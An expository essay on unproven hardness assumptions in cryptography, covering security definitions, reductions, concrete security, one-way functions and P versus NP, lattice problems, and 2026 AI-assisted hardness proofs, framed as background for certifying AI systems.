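# Unproven hardness assumptions in cryptography, and what they mean for certifying AI systems

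## What does a cryptographic guarantee say?

Cryptography is the study of how to keep data secret and authentic when somebody is trying to read or alter it. Its modern guarantees cover every efficient attack, including those nobody has thought of yet, but they hold only if certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. Researchers who want guarantees this strong for AI systems therefore have to ask which parts of a cryptographic guarantee could carry over, and whether the unproven assumptions make cryptography a weaker model for certifying AI than it first appears.

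The field's oldest task is secret communication. Two parties, by convention Alice and Bob, share a secret key and send messages over a channel on which an eavesdropper, Eve, can listen. An encryption scheme consists of three algorithms: one generates the key, one turns the key and a message into a ciphertext, and one turns the key and the ciphertext back into the message. Cryptographers assume that Eve knows all three algorithms and lacks only the key and the random bits that Alice and Bob draw. Auguste Kerckhoffs formulated this rule in the nineteenth century.

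In 1949 Claude Shannon gave the first rigorous definition of success at this task. A scheme has perfect secrecy if seeing the ciphertext leaves the probability of every possible message unchanged. The one-time pad meets this standard. Its key is a random string as long as the message, and its ciphertext is the XOR of the two, the operation that gives 1 where two strings differ and 0 where they agree. *Lecture 4* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026), a set of notes on an MIT lecture by the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, gives the example of the key 10111 and the message 00011, which combine to 10100. Every other five-bit message would produce the same ciphertext under exactly one key, so Eve learns nothing, however much computing power she has. Cryptographers call this information-theoretic security.

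Shannon proved that perfect secrecy requires at least as many possible keys as possible messages. His proof amounts to an attack in which an eavesdropper, Eve, decrypts the ciphertext under every possible key and lists the results. If there are fewer keys than messages, some messages never appear on the list, and she can rule them out. Barak's cryptography course notes describe a simple Python program that breaks every scheme with a 128-bit key and a 129-bit message in a similar way, but it has to work through as many as 2^128 keys, or about 3.4 × 10^38. Shannon's theorem rules out short keys only when Eve has unlimited time, and modern cryptography assumes that her time is limited.

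In *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, the opening lecture of an MIT course, Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) summarize the modern approach to cryptography in five steps: define the task, model the adversary, define a secure solution, build one, and prove that it meets the definition if a stated assumption holds. They propose applying the same steps to questions of trust in machine learning.

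### The security game

To define "secure" for a scheme with short keys, cryptographers measure effort with the security parameter, a number n that sets how much work an attack should take. In simple schemes, n is the length of the key in bits. Boneh and Shoup (2017), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, compare n to a dial. Increasing it makes the scheme harder to break, but it also lengthens the keys and slows encryption. Everyone, including the adversary, knows the value of n.

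An efficient adversary is any algorithm, known or not yet discovered, that runs in time polynomial in n and may use randomness. The adversary can choose the polynomial. In *Lecture 2* of her MIT course, Kalai (2025) points out that the honest parties run in some fixed polynomial time, say n^2, while the scheme must withstand attacks that take n^3 or n^50. She also allows the adversary a separate piece of advice for each value of n, prepared in advance with no limit on the computation used.

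A quantity is negligible if, as n grows, it eventually stays below 1/n^c for every constant c. The functions 2^-n and n^(-log n) are negligible, but 1/n^100 is not. This definition suits polynomial-time attackers because an attack with a negligible chance of success still has a negligible chance after polynomially many repetitions.

With these terms, security becomes a precisely defined contest. For the encryption of a single message under a secret key, the University of Virginia's *Computational Secrecy and Pseudorandom Generators*, a set of lecture notes, lists the moves in this order:

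1. The adversary picks two messages of equal length, m0 and m1.
2. The challenger, who stands for the honest user, draws a random key k and a random bit b.
3. The challenger encrypts m_b under k and hands over the ciphertext.
4. The adversary outputs a guess b' and wins if b' = b.

A coin flip wins half the time, so a break has to mean doing noticeably better than one half. The scheme is secure if the following holds:

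> For every efficient adversary A there is a negligible function μ such that, for every n, the probability that A wins is at most 1/2 + μ(n).

The excess over one half is the adversary's advantage. Kalai shows that requiring an advantage of exactly zero brings back Shannon's impossibility result. An adversary can guess a key at random, decrypt, and answer m0 or m1 if either comes out. If neither does, it flips a coin. This attack takes one decryption, and for a suitable pair of messages its advantage is on the order of 2^-n. Any scheme whose keys are shorter than its messages must allow an advantage of that size.

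### Worst-case adversary, random key

The guarantee begins with "for every efficient adversary," so it covers all efficient adversaries, whatever method they use. According to slides from George Mason University, a scheme is insecure if there is an efficient adversary and a polynomial p such that the adversary wins with probability at least 1/2 + 1/p(n) (stated more carefully, for infinitely many n). One successful attack is therefore enough to prove a scheme insecure. Proving it secure requires an argument that covers all efficient adversaries at once, which testing cannot provide, however many attacks fail.

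The challenger draws the key after the adversary's program is fixed. The guarantee would be false if the order were reversed, because for any particular key, a very short program with that key written into its code decrypts everything. A scheme can therefore guarantee only that no algorithm chosen beforehand does well against a key drawn afterwards. Kalai's advice strings do not weaken this guarantee, because they may depend on n but not on the key k.

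The probability in the guarantee is taken over the random key, the random bit b, and any coins that the encryption algorithm and the adversary flip. The adversary chooses the messages, so the guarantee covers a user who only ever sends "yes" or "no" as well as one who sends long texts. The probability is not taken over adversaries either, so nobody has to estimate how likely a clever attacker is or what attackers usually try. In *On Trust*, a talk to an audience at OpenAI, Goldwasser (2024) explains that the defender has no idea what the adversary's algorithm is and limits only its running time, within which any strategy is allowed.

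The guarantee depends on combining a worst-case adversary with a problem that the honest user draws at random. The user needs to control only her own random choices, and does not have to predict attackers' behaviour, which could change as soon as somebody had a new idea. This approach requires the problem to be hard on almost all the instances she might draw, which is a stronger demand than being hard on some. It also requires the draw to be fair. Moraitaki and Pulling warn that the guarantee fails entirely if the random bits become predictable. If a faulty program can produce only 2^20 different keys, Eve needs about a million trial decryptions, and the theorem does not apply because it assumes that keys are drawn from all 2^n.

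### One reduction, worked in full

Testing cannot establish a claim about every adversary, so cryptographers use a reduction, a procedure that turns any successful attack on a scheme into an algorithm for a problem assumed to be hard. *Lecture 3* (Kalai, 2025) gives one of the simplest examples, which answers Shannon's objection to short keys.

The building block is a pseudorandom generator, an efficient deterministic function G that stretches a random seed of n bits into a longer string of ℓ bits that no efficient algorithm can distinguish from ℓ truly random bits. Formally, let D be any algorithm that reads a string of ℓ bits and outputs 0 or 1. Its advantage as a distinguisher is the difference between the probability that it outputs 1 on G(k), for a random seed k, and the probability that it outputs 1 on a uniformly random string r. G is pseudorandom if this advantage is negligible for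 every efficient D. The outputs of G are still far from uniformly random, because they include at most 2^n of the 2^ℓ possible strings, and an algorithm with unlimited time could list them all.

The encryption scheme is a one-time pad with the stretched seed in place of the long key. Alice computes c = G(k) XOR m. Bob, who has the same k, computes G(k) XOR c and gets m back, because the two copies of G(k) cancel.

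Now suppose that some adversary A wins the security game against this scheme with probability 1/2 + e. From A one can build a distinguisher B for the generator. B receives a string r, which is either an output of G or truly random, and proceeds as follows:

1. Run A until it names its two messages m0 and m1.
2. Flip a coin to choose b.
3. Compute r XOR m_b, hand it to A as if it were a ciphertext, and wait for the guess b'.
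4. Output 1 (for "r came from the generator") if b' = b, and 0 otherwise.

If r is G(k) for a random k, then A receives a ciphertext drawn exactly as in the security game. A guesses correctly with probability 1/2 + e, so B outputs 1 with the same probability.

If r is truly random, then r XOR m_b is a one-time pad encryption. Its value is uniformly random whichever message was encrypted, so A's input carries no information about b. A therefore guesses correctly with probability exactly 1/2, and B outputs 1 with the same probability.

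The difference is e. For example, an adversary that wins 60 per cent of its games would give a distinguisher that outputs 1 on 60 per cent of the generator's strings and on 50 per cent of random ones. B takes barely longer than A because it adds only a coin flip and an XOR. If A is efficient and e is not negligible, B efficiently distinguishes G's output from random strings, so G is not a pseudorandom generator. Therefore, if G is pseudorandom, no efficient A can win with a non-negligible advantage.

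The argument uses only A's inputs and outputs, not how A works, so A could be a statistical test, a piece of number theory from the next century or a trained neural network. A half-page proof can therefore cover attacks nobody has invented, but it depends entirely on G. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call the result a win-win because either the scheme is secure, or someone has learned to solve a problem that experts believed to be hard. They quote the cryptographer Silvio Micali's remark that "Either way, science wins", but in the second case users' messages may become readable.

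### From "negligible" to a number of bits

An asymptotic guarantee, which covers only sufficiently large n, is little help in choosing a key length. A scheme can satisfy the definition even if anyone can break it at every n below one million, as long as nobody can break it above that. Boneh and Shoup warn that the formal terms capture the intuitive ones only crudely, and Kalai notes that practitioners think in concrete terms, with a fixed key size and a fixed limit on the attacker's computation, such as 2^128 operations. Cryptographers still use asymptotic guarantees because they make theorems much easier to prove.

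Concrete security replaces "efficient" and "negligible" with numbers. A scheme has 128 bits of security if, for every attack, the running time divided by the attacker's advantage is at least 2^128 operations. Boneh and Shoup suggest 10,000 computers running for ten years as an upper limit on what a determined and wealthy attacker can do. If each computer performs ten billion operations a second, that is about 2^75 operations.

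Reductions differ in quality by this measure. The one above is nearly perfect, because it turns an advantage of e against the scheme into an advantage of e against the generator. (Some authors measure the advantage against encryption as the gap between the adversary's behaviour on m0 and on m1. Boneh and Shoup show that this gap is twice as large, so on that scale the same proof loses a factor of 2, or one bit.) Many reductions lose far more, and another proof in Kalai's lecture shows how.

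Suppose we assume only that nobody can predict the next bit of G's output from the bits before it. Kalai proves that G is then pseudorandom. Take any distinguisher D with advantage ε, and consider ℓ + 1 strings, numbered from 0 to ℓ. String i takes its first i bits from the generator and the rest from coin flips, so string 0 is purely random and string ℓ is a genuine output. D's probability of outputting 1 differs by ε between these two strings, so it must change by at least ε/ℓ between some pair of neighboring strings. Those neighbors differ only in where a single bit came from, so one can turn D into a predictor for that bit, though the predictor's advantage may be no better than ε/ℓ.

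If Alice stretches her seed to 2^30 bits, enough to encrypt a file of 134 megabytes, the loss is a factor of 2^30. An attack on the encryption that takes time t and has advantage ε yields a predictor with roughly the same running time and an advantage 2^30 times smaller, so the predictor's ratio of running time to advantage is 2^30 · t/ε. Assume that this ratio is at least 2^128 for any predictor of G's bits. Then the proof guarantees only that t/ε is at least 2^98, so **a 128-bit assumption gives a 98-bit guarantee**. An attack of that size is still far beyond the 10,000 computers, but a second loss of 2^30 elsewhere in a larger system would leave 68 bits, which is not far beyond them. Alice can restore the 128-bit guarantee for her file by choosing n large enough that the assumption holds at 158 bits, but this makes encryption slower.

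The asymptotic definition ignores these losses, because a polynomial factor times a negligible function is still negligible. In *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption*, Bellare, Desai and colleagues (1997) compared four definitions of secure encryption that are asymptotically equivalent, since each reduces to the others in polynomial time. Once they counted the losses, they found that some definitions were stronger than others. A reduction can also lose in running time if the algorithm it builds is much slower than the attack it started from. Ghoshal, Tessaro and colleagues (2022), in *Hiding in Plain Sight*, also count memory, because some problems are much easier for an attacker with a lot of storage.

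A lossy reduction that leaves room for a 2^98 attack may only mean that nobody has found a better proof, but sometimes the attack exists. Chatterjee, Menezes and Sarkar (2012), in *Another look at tightness*, examined message authentication codes, which attach a short tag to a message so that the receiver can detect tampering. The natural proof for a system with many users loses security compared with the proof for one user. Suppose 2^30 users have 128-bit keys, and an attacker obtains every user's tag on the same message. She tries keys one after another, computing the message's tag under each and comparing it with the whole collection. Each trial has 2^30 chances of hitting somebody's key, so she expects a hit after about 2^98 trials. She cannot choose whose key she finds, but any user's key may be enough for her. Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that proofs of this kind have questionable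 practical value if designers set key lengths without accounting for the loss. Chatterjee, Koblitz and colleagues (2017), in *Another look at tightness II*, complained that leading researchers often fail to take the matter seriously even for protocols of practical importance.

### Four things a user relies on

Someone who sends a file as G(k) XOR m and trusts the security proof relies on a definition, a hardness assumption, a reduction and an implementation. Each can fail separately, and the evidence of failure would be different for each.

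The definition is a human judgement about what matters. The game above involves one ciphertext and an Eve who only listens. If Alice uses the same k for a second message, Eve can XOR the two ciphertexts to cancel the pads and get the XOR of the two messages. If she knows one message, she can then read the other. Kalai remarks that similar attacks have happened in practice. An active attacker can also flip a bit of the ciphertext in transit, which flips the same bit of the message and could change the amount on a payment order. Neither attack contradicts the theorem. Cryptographers respond by defining more demanding games, such as one where the adversary may first see encryptions of messages it chooses, and then building schemes that meet them. But no proof can show that a game covers everything a given user needs.

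The hardness assumption is the unproven claim that no efficient algorithm solves a stated problem, except with negligible probability. Here it is the claim that G is pseudorandom. Goldwasser insists that an assumption should be clear and independent of the scheme, since otherwise one could simply assume that the scheme is secure. The assumption about G only partly meets that standard. A more basic assumption is that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. Kalai states without proof a theorem that if one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators. The hardness assumption is also the only part of the guarantee that can fail without anyone having made a mistake. Even if the definition suits the user, the proof is correct and the software is flawless, a new algorithm can still undo the guarantee for everyone who relied on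 the same problem.

The reduction is an ordinary mathematical proof. It may contain an error or lose more bits of security than the designer noticed, but any competent reader can check it line by line, and a correct reduction stays correct whatever attackers discover later.

The implementation is the program and the machine that draw k and compute G(k) XOR m. The theorem describes three mathematical functions and an adversary who sees only the information the game specifies. A real device also takes time, uses power and gets its random bits from some physical source. An attacker who learns the key by timing the device has not refuted the assumption or the proof.

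## Which unproven claims does it rest on?

Pseudorandom generators like the G in Alice's scheme exist if one-way functions do. The converse also holds, because anyone who could recover seeds from G's outputs could tell those outputs from random strings, at least half of which have no seed. Impagliazzo and Luby proved in 1989 that every secure encryption scheme with keys shorter than its messages yields a one-way function. So the weakest assumption that can support such short keys is that one-way functions exist, which nobody has proved.

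### One-way functions and P ≠ NP

A function f on bit strings is one-way if a polynomial-time algorithm computes it and the following holds:

> For every efficient adversary A there is a negligible function μ such that, for every n, when A is given n and f(x) for a uniformly random n-bit string x, it outputs some x' with f(x') = f(x) with probability at most μ(n).

To invert f(x), the adversary may return any input that f maps to the same value, not necessarily x. The function that maps every n-bit string to n zeros is therefore not one-way, even though it destroys all information about x, because any guess is correct. The best-known candidate one-way function is multiplication of two large primes, which is easy to compute and, as far as anyone knows, hard to undo on an ordinary computer.

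The reason a proof is out of reach involves two classes of yes-or-no problems, P and NP. P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. NP contains those where every "yes" answer has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. In 3-SAT, the standard example, the input is a logical formula made of clauses with three terms each, such as "a or not b or c", and the question is whether some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies every clause. A satisfying assignment is the proof of a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it in polynomial time, and 3-SAT is NP-hard.

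If P = NP, one-way functions do not exist, because every efficiently computable function f can be inverted efficiently. Given y = f(x) for an unknown n-bit x, we can find an input that maps to y one bit at a time. We first ask whether some input beginning with 0 maps to y. This question is in NP, because any such input proves that the answer is yes, so by assumption a fast algorithm answers it. If the answer is yes, we set the first bit to 0, and otherwise to 1. We then ask the same question about each later bit, keeping the earlier bits fixed, and have the whole input after n questions.

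A proof that some function is one-way would therefore prove P ≠ NP, the central open problem of theoretical computer science. In Quanta Magazine's *Complexity Theory’s 50-Year Journey to the Limits of Knowledge* (2023), Michael Sipser of MIT, who worked on the problem for years in the 1980s, compares searching for a proof to going into the wilderness without a road map.

Nobody knows whether, conversely, P ≠ NP would imply that one-way functions exist. P ≠ NP means only that every efficient algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas. Those formulas could be so rare that a random draw would almost never produce one, and they could differ from one algorithm to the next.

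Even claims about the worst case can turn out to be too strong. In 1999 Impagliazzo and Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which states that for some constant δ > 0 no algorithm solves 3-SAT on n variables in 2^(δn) steps. This is much stronger than P ≠ NP, and hundreds of papers rely on it. On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that an AI model had disproved it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) accepts the result and gives the new algorithms' running time as 2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n. But The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, an MIT researcher who had long doubted the hypothesis, are helping to organize an independent review.

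Even if the proofs are correct, the new algorithms are far slower than polynomial time, so P ≠ NP is as plausible as before. The algorithms also have no practical use. *Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (2026) assumes the proofs are correct and examines formulas with a bounded ratio of clauses to variables. It calculates that the guaranteed running time of OpenAI's interpolation algorithm can beat a search through all 2^n assignments only if the formula has more than 2^(10^9) variables and clauses. Brunner and colleagues propose using a weaker hypothesis from 1990 instead of the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), and they show that many results that relied on ETH would still hold with a slightly smaller exponent. Standard encryption schemes do not depend on either hypothesis. But 3-SAT is among the most closely studied problems in the field, and most specialists may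 have been wrong about how hard it is.

### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo's 1995 paper *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* describes five worlds we might be living in, and nobody has ruled out any of them.

| World | What is true there | What cryptography is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Only schemes with information-theoretic security |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case, but easy on average under every distribution that anyone can sample efficiently | The same as in Algorithmica |
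| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but one-way functions do not exist | Still no encryption with short keys |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not | Secret-key encryption, message authentication and digital signatures |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | All of the above, and strangers can agree on a secret over a public channel |

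Impagliazzo illustrates the differences with a schoolteacher who wants to embarrass the young Carl Friedrich Gauss with a problem he cannot solve. In Heuristica, hard problems exist, but finding one would take the teacher about as long as solving it would take Gauss. In Pessiland, the teacher can easily produce problems that defeat Gauss, but cannot produce the answers to show the class. In Minicrypt, the teacher draws x at random, writes f(x) on the blackboard and keeps x as the answer.

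Average-case hardness, which Pessiland has, is still not enough for cryptography. The honest user has to generate a hard problem together with its solution, because the solution is the key. A one-way function makes this possible, and it is enough for everything in the Minicrypt row, including signatures, which anyone can verify but only the key's owner can produce.

Public-key encryption appears to need a stronger assumption than the existence of one-way functions. Anyone can use Alice's published key to encrypt a message to her, but only she should be able to decrypt it easily, so the underlying problem needs a hidden shortcut. Impagliazzo and Rudich showed in 1989 that no construction can provide this if it uses a one-way function only as a black box, feeding it inputs and reading the outputs. Known public-key schemes instead assume the hardness of particular problems with additional structure,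 such as factoring, discrete logarithms or lattice problems. If one of these assumptions fails, the schemes that rely on it are insecure even if one-way functions exist.

### The choice of distribution

An assumption about average-case hardness has to state how the instances are drawn. For example, half of all integers are even and a third are divisible by 3, so a program that tries only 2 and 3 finds a factor of two-thirds of all large integers drawn at random. Multiplying two random integers gives a number that is even easier to factor in this way, because the product is divisible by 2 three times out of four.

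Cryptographers therefore pose the problem on products of two random primes of the same length. Such primes are easy to find, because about one integer in 710 near 2^1024 is prime and there are fast tests for primality. The hardness assumption is that no efficient adversary can factor N = pq, for random n-bit primes p and q, except with negligible probability. This assumption does not follow from factoring being hard in the worst case, since the hard integers might be of some other form.

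Some products of two primes are easy to factor. If p and q are close together, their product N is the difference between a square just above N and a small square, and a short search finds both squares. For example, 8051 = 90² - 7² = (90 - 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97. Random 1,024-bit primes are almost never close enough for this to work, so the weakness does not affect users who choose p and q independently at random. It would affect someone who picked p and then used the next prime as q.

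Hard instances can be rare in the distribution, however. If one multiplies pairs of random 1,024-bit integers without checking whether they are prime, both numbers are prime in about one pair in 500,000. Andrew Yao showed in 1982 how to build a one-way function from a function that is hard to invert on only a small but non-negligible share of inputs. The user applies the function to many independent inputs, and the adversary has to invert every output. With several million pairs, at least one product is almost certain to be hard to factor. This takes far more computation than drawing primes, but it lets theorists assume much less than hardness on almost all instances.

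### From one per cent of instances to all of them

For some problems an algorithm that works on a small share of instances can be made to work on all of them. The discrete logarithm is the standard example. Take a group with q elements in which every element is a power of a fixed element g. Given y = g^x, the task is to find x. Suppose an algorithm A solves this for 1 per cent of all y and fails on the rest. To solve it for a particular y, proceed as follows:

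1. Draw r uniformly from 0 to q - 1 and compute y' = y·g^r.
2. Run A on y' and call its answer z.
3. Check whether g^z = y'. If so, output z - r, reduced modulo q. If not, start again with a new r.

Because y' = g^(x+r) and r is uniform, y' is a uniformly random element of the group, whatever x is. So A succeeds on each try with probability 1 per cent, independently of previous tries, and the expected number of tries is 100. The chance of 1,000 failures in a row is below 1 in 20,000. When A succeeds, z = x + r, and subtracting r gives x.

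The trick works modulo 11, for example, where the powers of 2 run through all ten non-zero numbers. Suppose A can find only one logarithm, that of 9, which is 6. To find the logarithm of 7, we multiply 7 by random powers 2^r until the result is 9. This happens at r = 9, because 2^9 leaves 6 after division by 11, and 7 × 6 = 42 leaves 9. The logarithm of 7 is therefore 6 - 9 = -3, which is 7 modulo 10. As a check, 2^7 = 128 leaves 7. In a real group with about 2^256 elements, an A that could find only one logarithm would be useless, because the search would take about 2^256 tries.

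Cryptographers call this a random self-reduction. It shows that if an efficient algorithm can solve a non-negligible share of discrete logarithm instances in a group, another can solve every instance in that group. The user's random y is therefore about as safe as the hardest y in the group, which removes the gap between worst-case and average-case hardness.

The reduction does not show that even the hardest y is hard. It is also valid in groups where every instance is easy, and some such groups exist. If q is a product of small primes only, one can compute the logarithm modulo each prime separately and combine the answers. The reduction also cannot carry hardness from one group to another. RSA, the encryption scheme associated with factoring, has the same limitation. For a fixed modulus N, an attacker can randomize the ciphertext and get the same all-or-nothing result, but no known reduction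 turns an arbitrary product of two primes into a random one. The worst-case claim for the discrete logarithm remains unproved, and no known result derives it from P ≠ NP.

### Why P ≠ NP has not been enough

The natural next step would be a similar reduction from an NP-hard problem. Suppose somebody found a way to decide any 3-SAT formula using an algorithm that inverts some function f on random inputs. Then f would be one-way unless every problem in NP had an efficient randomized algorithm, and secret-key cryptography would rest on little more than P ≠ NP. Nobody has found such a reduction, and two papers from 2006 explain why.

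Bogdanov and Trevisan studied non-adaptive reductions from an NP-complete problem (one that is both in NP and NP-hard) to solving a problem in NP on average. A non-adaptive reduction chooses all its questions to the average-case solver before it receives any answers. They proved that if such a reduction exists, then the polynomial hierarchy, an infinite sequence of complexity classes built on top of NP, collapses to its third level. Akavia, Goldreich, Goldwasser and Moshkovitz studied the case where the average-case problem is inverting a one-way function. They showed that a non-adaptive reduction would then imply that short interactive proofs exist that a formula has no satisfying assignment, which experts find even less plausible than that collapse.

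These results work by turning the reduction into a proof system, in which an all-powerful prover tries to convince a verifier with limited time that a formula is unsatisfiable. The verifier runs the reduction on the formula and sends its questions, each of the form "find an input that f maps to y", to the prover. She can check any input he returns by applying f, so he can cheat only by claiming that some y has no such input when it does. To catch this, she sends many questions and compares the share he answers with the share that should have answers. The proof has to supply that second share by other means. If the two match, he has hidden almost nothing, and the reduction's verdict on the formula is reliable. Most complexity theorists doubt that unsatisfiable formulas have short proofs in general, so they also doubt that the reduction exists.

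This argument depends on the reductions being non-adaptive. If later questions depend on earlier answers, a dishonest prover can use a few false answers to steer the verifier towards questions that suit him, and the count no longer protects her. Akavia and colleagues also claimed a result for adaptive reductions, but only for functions where one can efficiently verify how many inputs lead to a given output. They withdrew it in 2010 after finding a gap in the proof, and Bogdanov and Brzuska proved it in 2015. The question is still open for adaptive reductions to inverting functions in general.

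The theorems also assume that the reduction treats the average-case solver as a black box, so they do not cover proofs that use the solver's code or the fact that it runs in polynomial time. If the unlikely consequences are false, the theorems rule out the kind of proof that cryptographers write most often, but they leave open whether P ≠ NP implies that one-way functions exist.

### One-way functions and Kolmogorov complexity

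The most promising way around this obstacle comes from meta-complexity, the study of how hard it is to compute how complex something is. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has a very short program, while a typical random string has none much shorter than itself. No algorithm computes this quantity for every string, so researchers add a time limit. For a polynomial t, K^t(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints the n-bit string x within t(n) steps.

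Liu and Pass proved in 2020 that one-way functions exist if and only if K^t is mildly hard to compute on average. "Mildly hard on average" means that, for some polynomial p, every efficient algorithm gets K^t wrong on at least a fraction 1/p(n) of all n-bit strings.

The one-way function is built from a function f that takes a length ℓ and a program of ℓ bits, runs the program for t(n) steps, and outputs ℓ and whatever the program printed. Someone who can invert f can find K^t(x) by trying ℓ = 1, 2, 3, ... until an inversion of (ℓ, x) succeeds. Every n-bit string x has a program of roughly n bits that contains x and prints it. Random inputs to f therefore produce each x, paired with its true K^t(x), often enough that a good inverter works for nearly all x. So if K^t is mildly hard to compute, f is hard to invert on a non-negligible share of inputs, and Yao's repetition turns it into a one-way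 function.

In the other direction, a one-way function gives a pseudorandom generator. Each of its outputs has a short program, made up of the seed and the generator's code, while random strings have no short program. An algorithm that computed K^t would therefore distinguish the two. However, an algorithm allowed to fail on a small share of strings might fail on exactly the generator's outputs. Liu and Pass solved this by building a generator whose outputs make up too large a share of all strings for the algorithm to fail on all of them.

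Leonid Levin had earlier constructed an explicit function that is one-way if any function is, but it works by simulating all short programs and offers little insight. Computing K^t is a natural problem that people had studied since the 1960s for other reasons, and its instances are uniformly random strings, so nobody has to look for a good distribution, as they do with primes. The theorem does not connect one-way functions to P ≠ NP, because K^t might be easy to compute for most strings even if it is hard for some. In 2023 Hirahara came closer by proving that one-way functions exist if and only if NP is hard in the worst case and a generalization of K^t, which measures the complexity of a string relative to a probability distribution, is NP-hard to approximate under randomized reductions. Both conditions concern the worst case. Proving the NP-hardness result would show that Heuristica and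 Pessiland do not exist, but nobody has proved it.

### Lattices: hard on average if hard in the worst case

Lattice problems have a stronger link to worst-case hardness than factoring or discrete logarithms do. A lattice is a regular grid of points in n dimensions, formed by adding whole-number multiples of n basis vectors. The shortest vector problem is to find the shortest non-zero vector in the grid, and the closest vector problem is to find the grid point nearest to a given target (Weisstein, *Closest Vector Problem*). Both are easy in two dimensions, but no known algorithm solves them in a reasonable time in several hundred dimensions when the basis vectors are long and nearly parallel.

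Approximate versions allow an error factor γ. For the closest vector problem, this means distinguishing targets within distance r of the lattice from targets farther away than γ·r. A larger γ makes this easier.

In 1996 Miklós Ajtai described a function whose random instances are as hard as the worst instances of an approximate lattice problem. The function multiplies a random matrix by a vector of zeros and ones and reduces the result modulo q. The matrix has n rows, many more columns, and entries that are integers modulo q. Ajtai proved that anyone who can invert this function for a non-negligible share of matrices can approximate the shortest vector length in every n-dimensional lattice, within a factor polynomial in n. The reduction samples points near the given lattice with enough random noise to hide the lattice's structure, so that they look like the columns of a random matrix. Solving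 the random problem then gives a way to combine these points into a short lattice vector. The noise makes that vector longer than the shortest one, which accounts for the approximation factor.

Oded Regev extended the idea to public-key encryption in 2005 with a problem called learning with errors. An attacker receives many linear equations in n unknown numbers modulo q, each with a small random error, and has to find the unknowns. Without the errors, school algebra would be enough. Regev proved that an efficient algorithm for random instances would give an efficient quantum algorithm for approximating shortest vectors in every lattice, within a factor of roughly n^1.5 for the parameters of his encryption scheme. Later work replaced the quantum reduction with classical ones for some versions of the problem.

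These theorems reduce every instance of one lattice problem to random instances of another, which nobody has achieved for factoring. But the first problem is to approximate within a factor of about n or more, and complexity theorists have good reason to think it is not NP-hard. Aharonov and Regev proved in 2005 that at a factor of C√n, for some constant C, there are short proofs both that a target is close to the lattice and that it is far away. If approximation within C√n were NP-hard, there would also be short proofs that formulas are unsatisfiable, so NP would equal coNP. The same kind of consequence is an obstacle to the reductions discussed above. Gao (2026), in *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction*, notes that any C above about 0.37 will do.

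### The 2026 results on the closest vector problem

Peter van Emde Boas proved in 1981 that the exact closest vector problem (CVP) is NP-hard. In *Approximating CVP to within almost-polynomial factors is NP-hard*, Dinur, Kindler and colleagues (2003) extended this to approximation within a factor of n^(c/log log n), for some constant c > 0. For large enough n, this factor is smaller than any fixed positive power of n, including √n. NP-hardness was not proved for a larger factor for more than twenty years.

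On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published a proof that approximation within n^(1/400) is NP-hard, one of ten results in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. According to the company, an internal version of its model Astra generated the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then wrote each proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The tokens needed to solve all ten problems would have cost about $2,000 at the company's prices for another of its models.

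The proof is a reduction from 3-SAT. It turns a formula into a lattice and a target so that the target lies close to the lattice if the formula is satisfiable, and at least n^(1/400) times farther away if it is not. The reduction has to create this gap without first determining whether the formula is satisfiable. Researchers had previously relied on the elaborate theory of probabilistically checkable proofs to do this. The new reduction instead encodes possible assignments and clauses directly as words of a Reed–Solomon code, a standard error-correcting code built from polynomials, and then converts the code into a lattice by a known method.

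In *AI Lattice Proofs with Chris Peikert* (2026), an episode of the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever recorded in mid-August, Peikert, a lattice cryptographer, called the argument elegant and really original, and said he would not have expected the statement to be true, let alone provable. The exponent 1/400 had no special significance. He said that a model could improve it to 1/28 by choosing better numbers in the same proof, and that others soon reached 1/8. He credited the final step, to just below 1/2, to a pseudonymous Twitter user who had kept prompting models.

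*Hardness of Euclidean Closest Vector within n^(1/2-ε) and Binary Nearest Codeword* (Song, 2026) gives the written proof of that step, showing that the closest vector problem is NP-hard to approximate within n^(1/2-ε) for every fixed ε > 0. By Aharonov and Regev's theorem, this is essentially the largest factor for which NP-hardness can hold unless NP = coNP. The abstract does not mention AI, so it is unclear how much the model contributed to the written proof.

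Song's paper is still a preprint. By the end of October, Gao had worked through the proof for an exposition for graduate students, extended it to other number systems and found a more efficient reduction, with some assistance from GPT-6 Astra. This work is some evidence that the proof is correct, but it does not replace peer review. The reduction remains purely theoretical. By Gao's calculation, hardness within a factor of N^0.45 requires a lattice whose dimension N grows roughly as the 485th power of the number of variables and clauses in the Boolean formula.

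These results do not make lattice cryptography provably secure. Peikert told the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever that cryptography is entirely outside their range. Cryptography uses lattice problems with approximation factors such as n, n^1.5 or n². In dimension 1,000, n^(1/400) is about 1.02 and √n is about 32, while n^1.5 is about 32,000. The best polynomial-time algorithms achieve only much larger factors, nearly exponential in n. Peikert finds it somewhat reassuring that the NP-hard range now ends so close to the range cryptographers use, but he called this "kind of a vibes thing" and not a formal result.

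The reassurance is limited. A polynomial-time algorithm for approximation factors below √n would imply P = NP, but one for factors above √n would contradict nothing that complexity theorists believe about NP-hard problems. Approximating within a factor of n could therefore be easy even if P ≠ NP. The two ranges also concern different problems, since the theorems of Ajtai and Regev start from shortest vectors and related problems.

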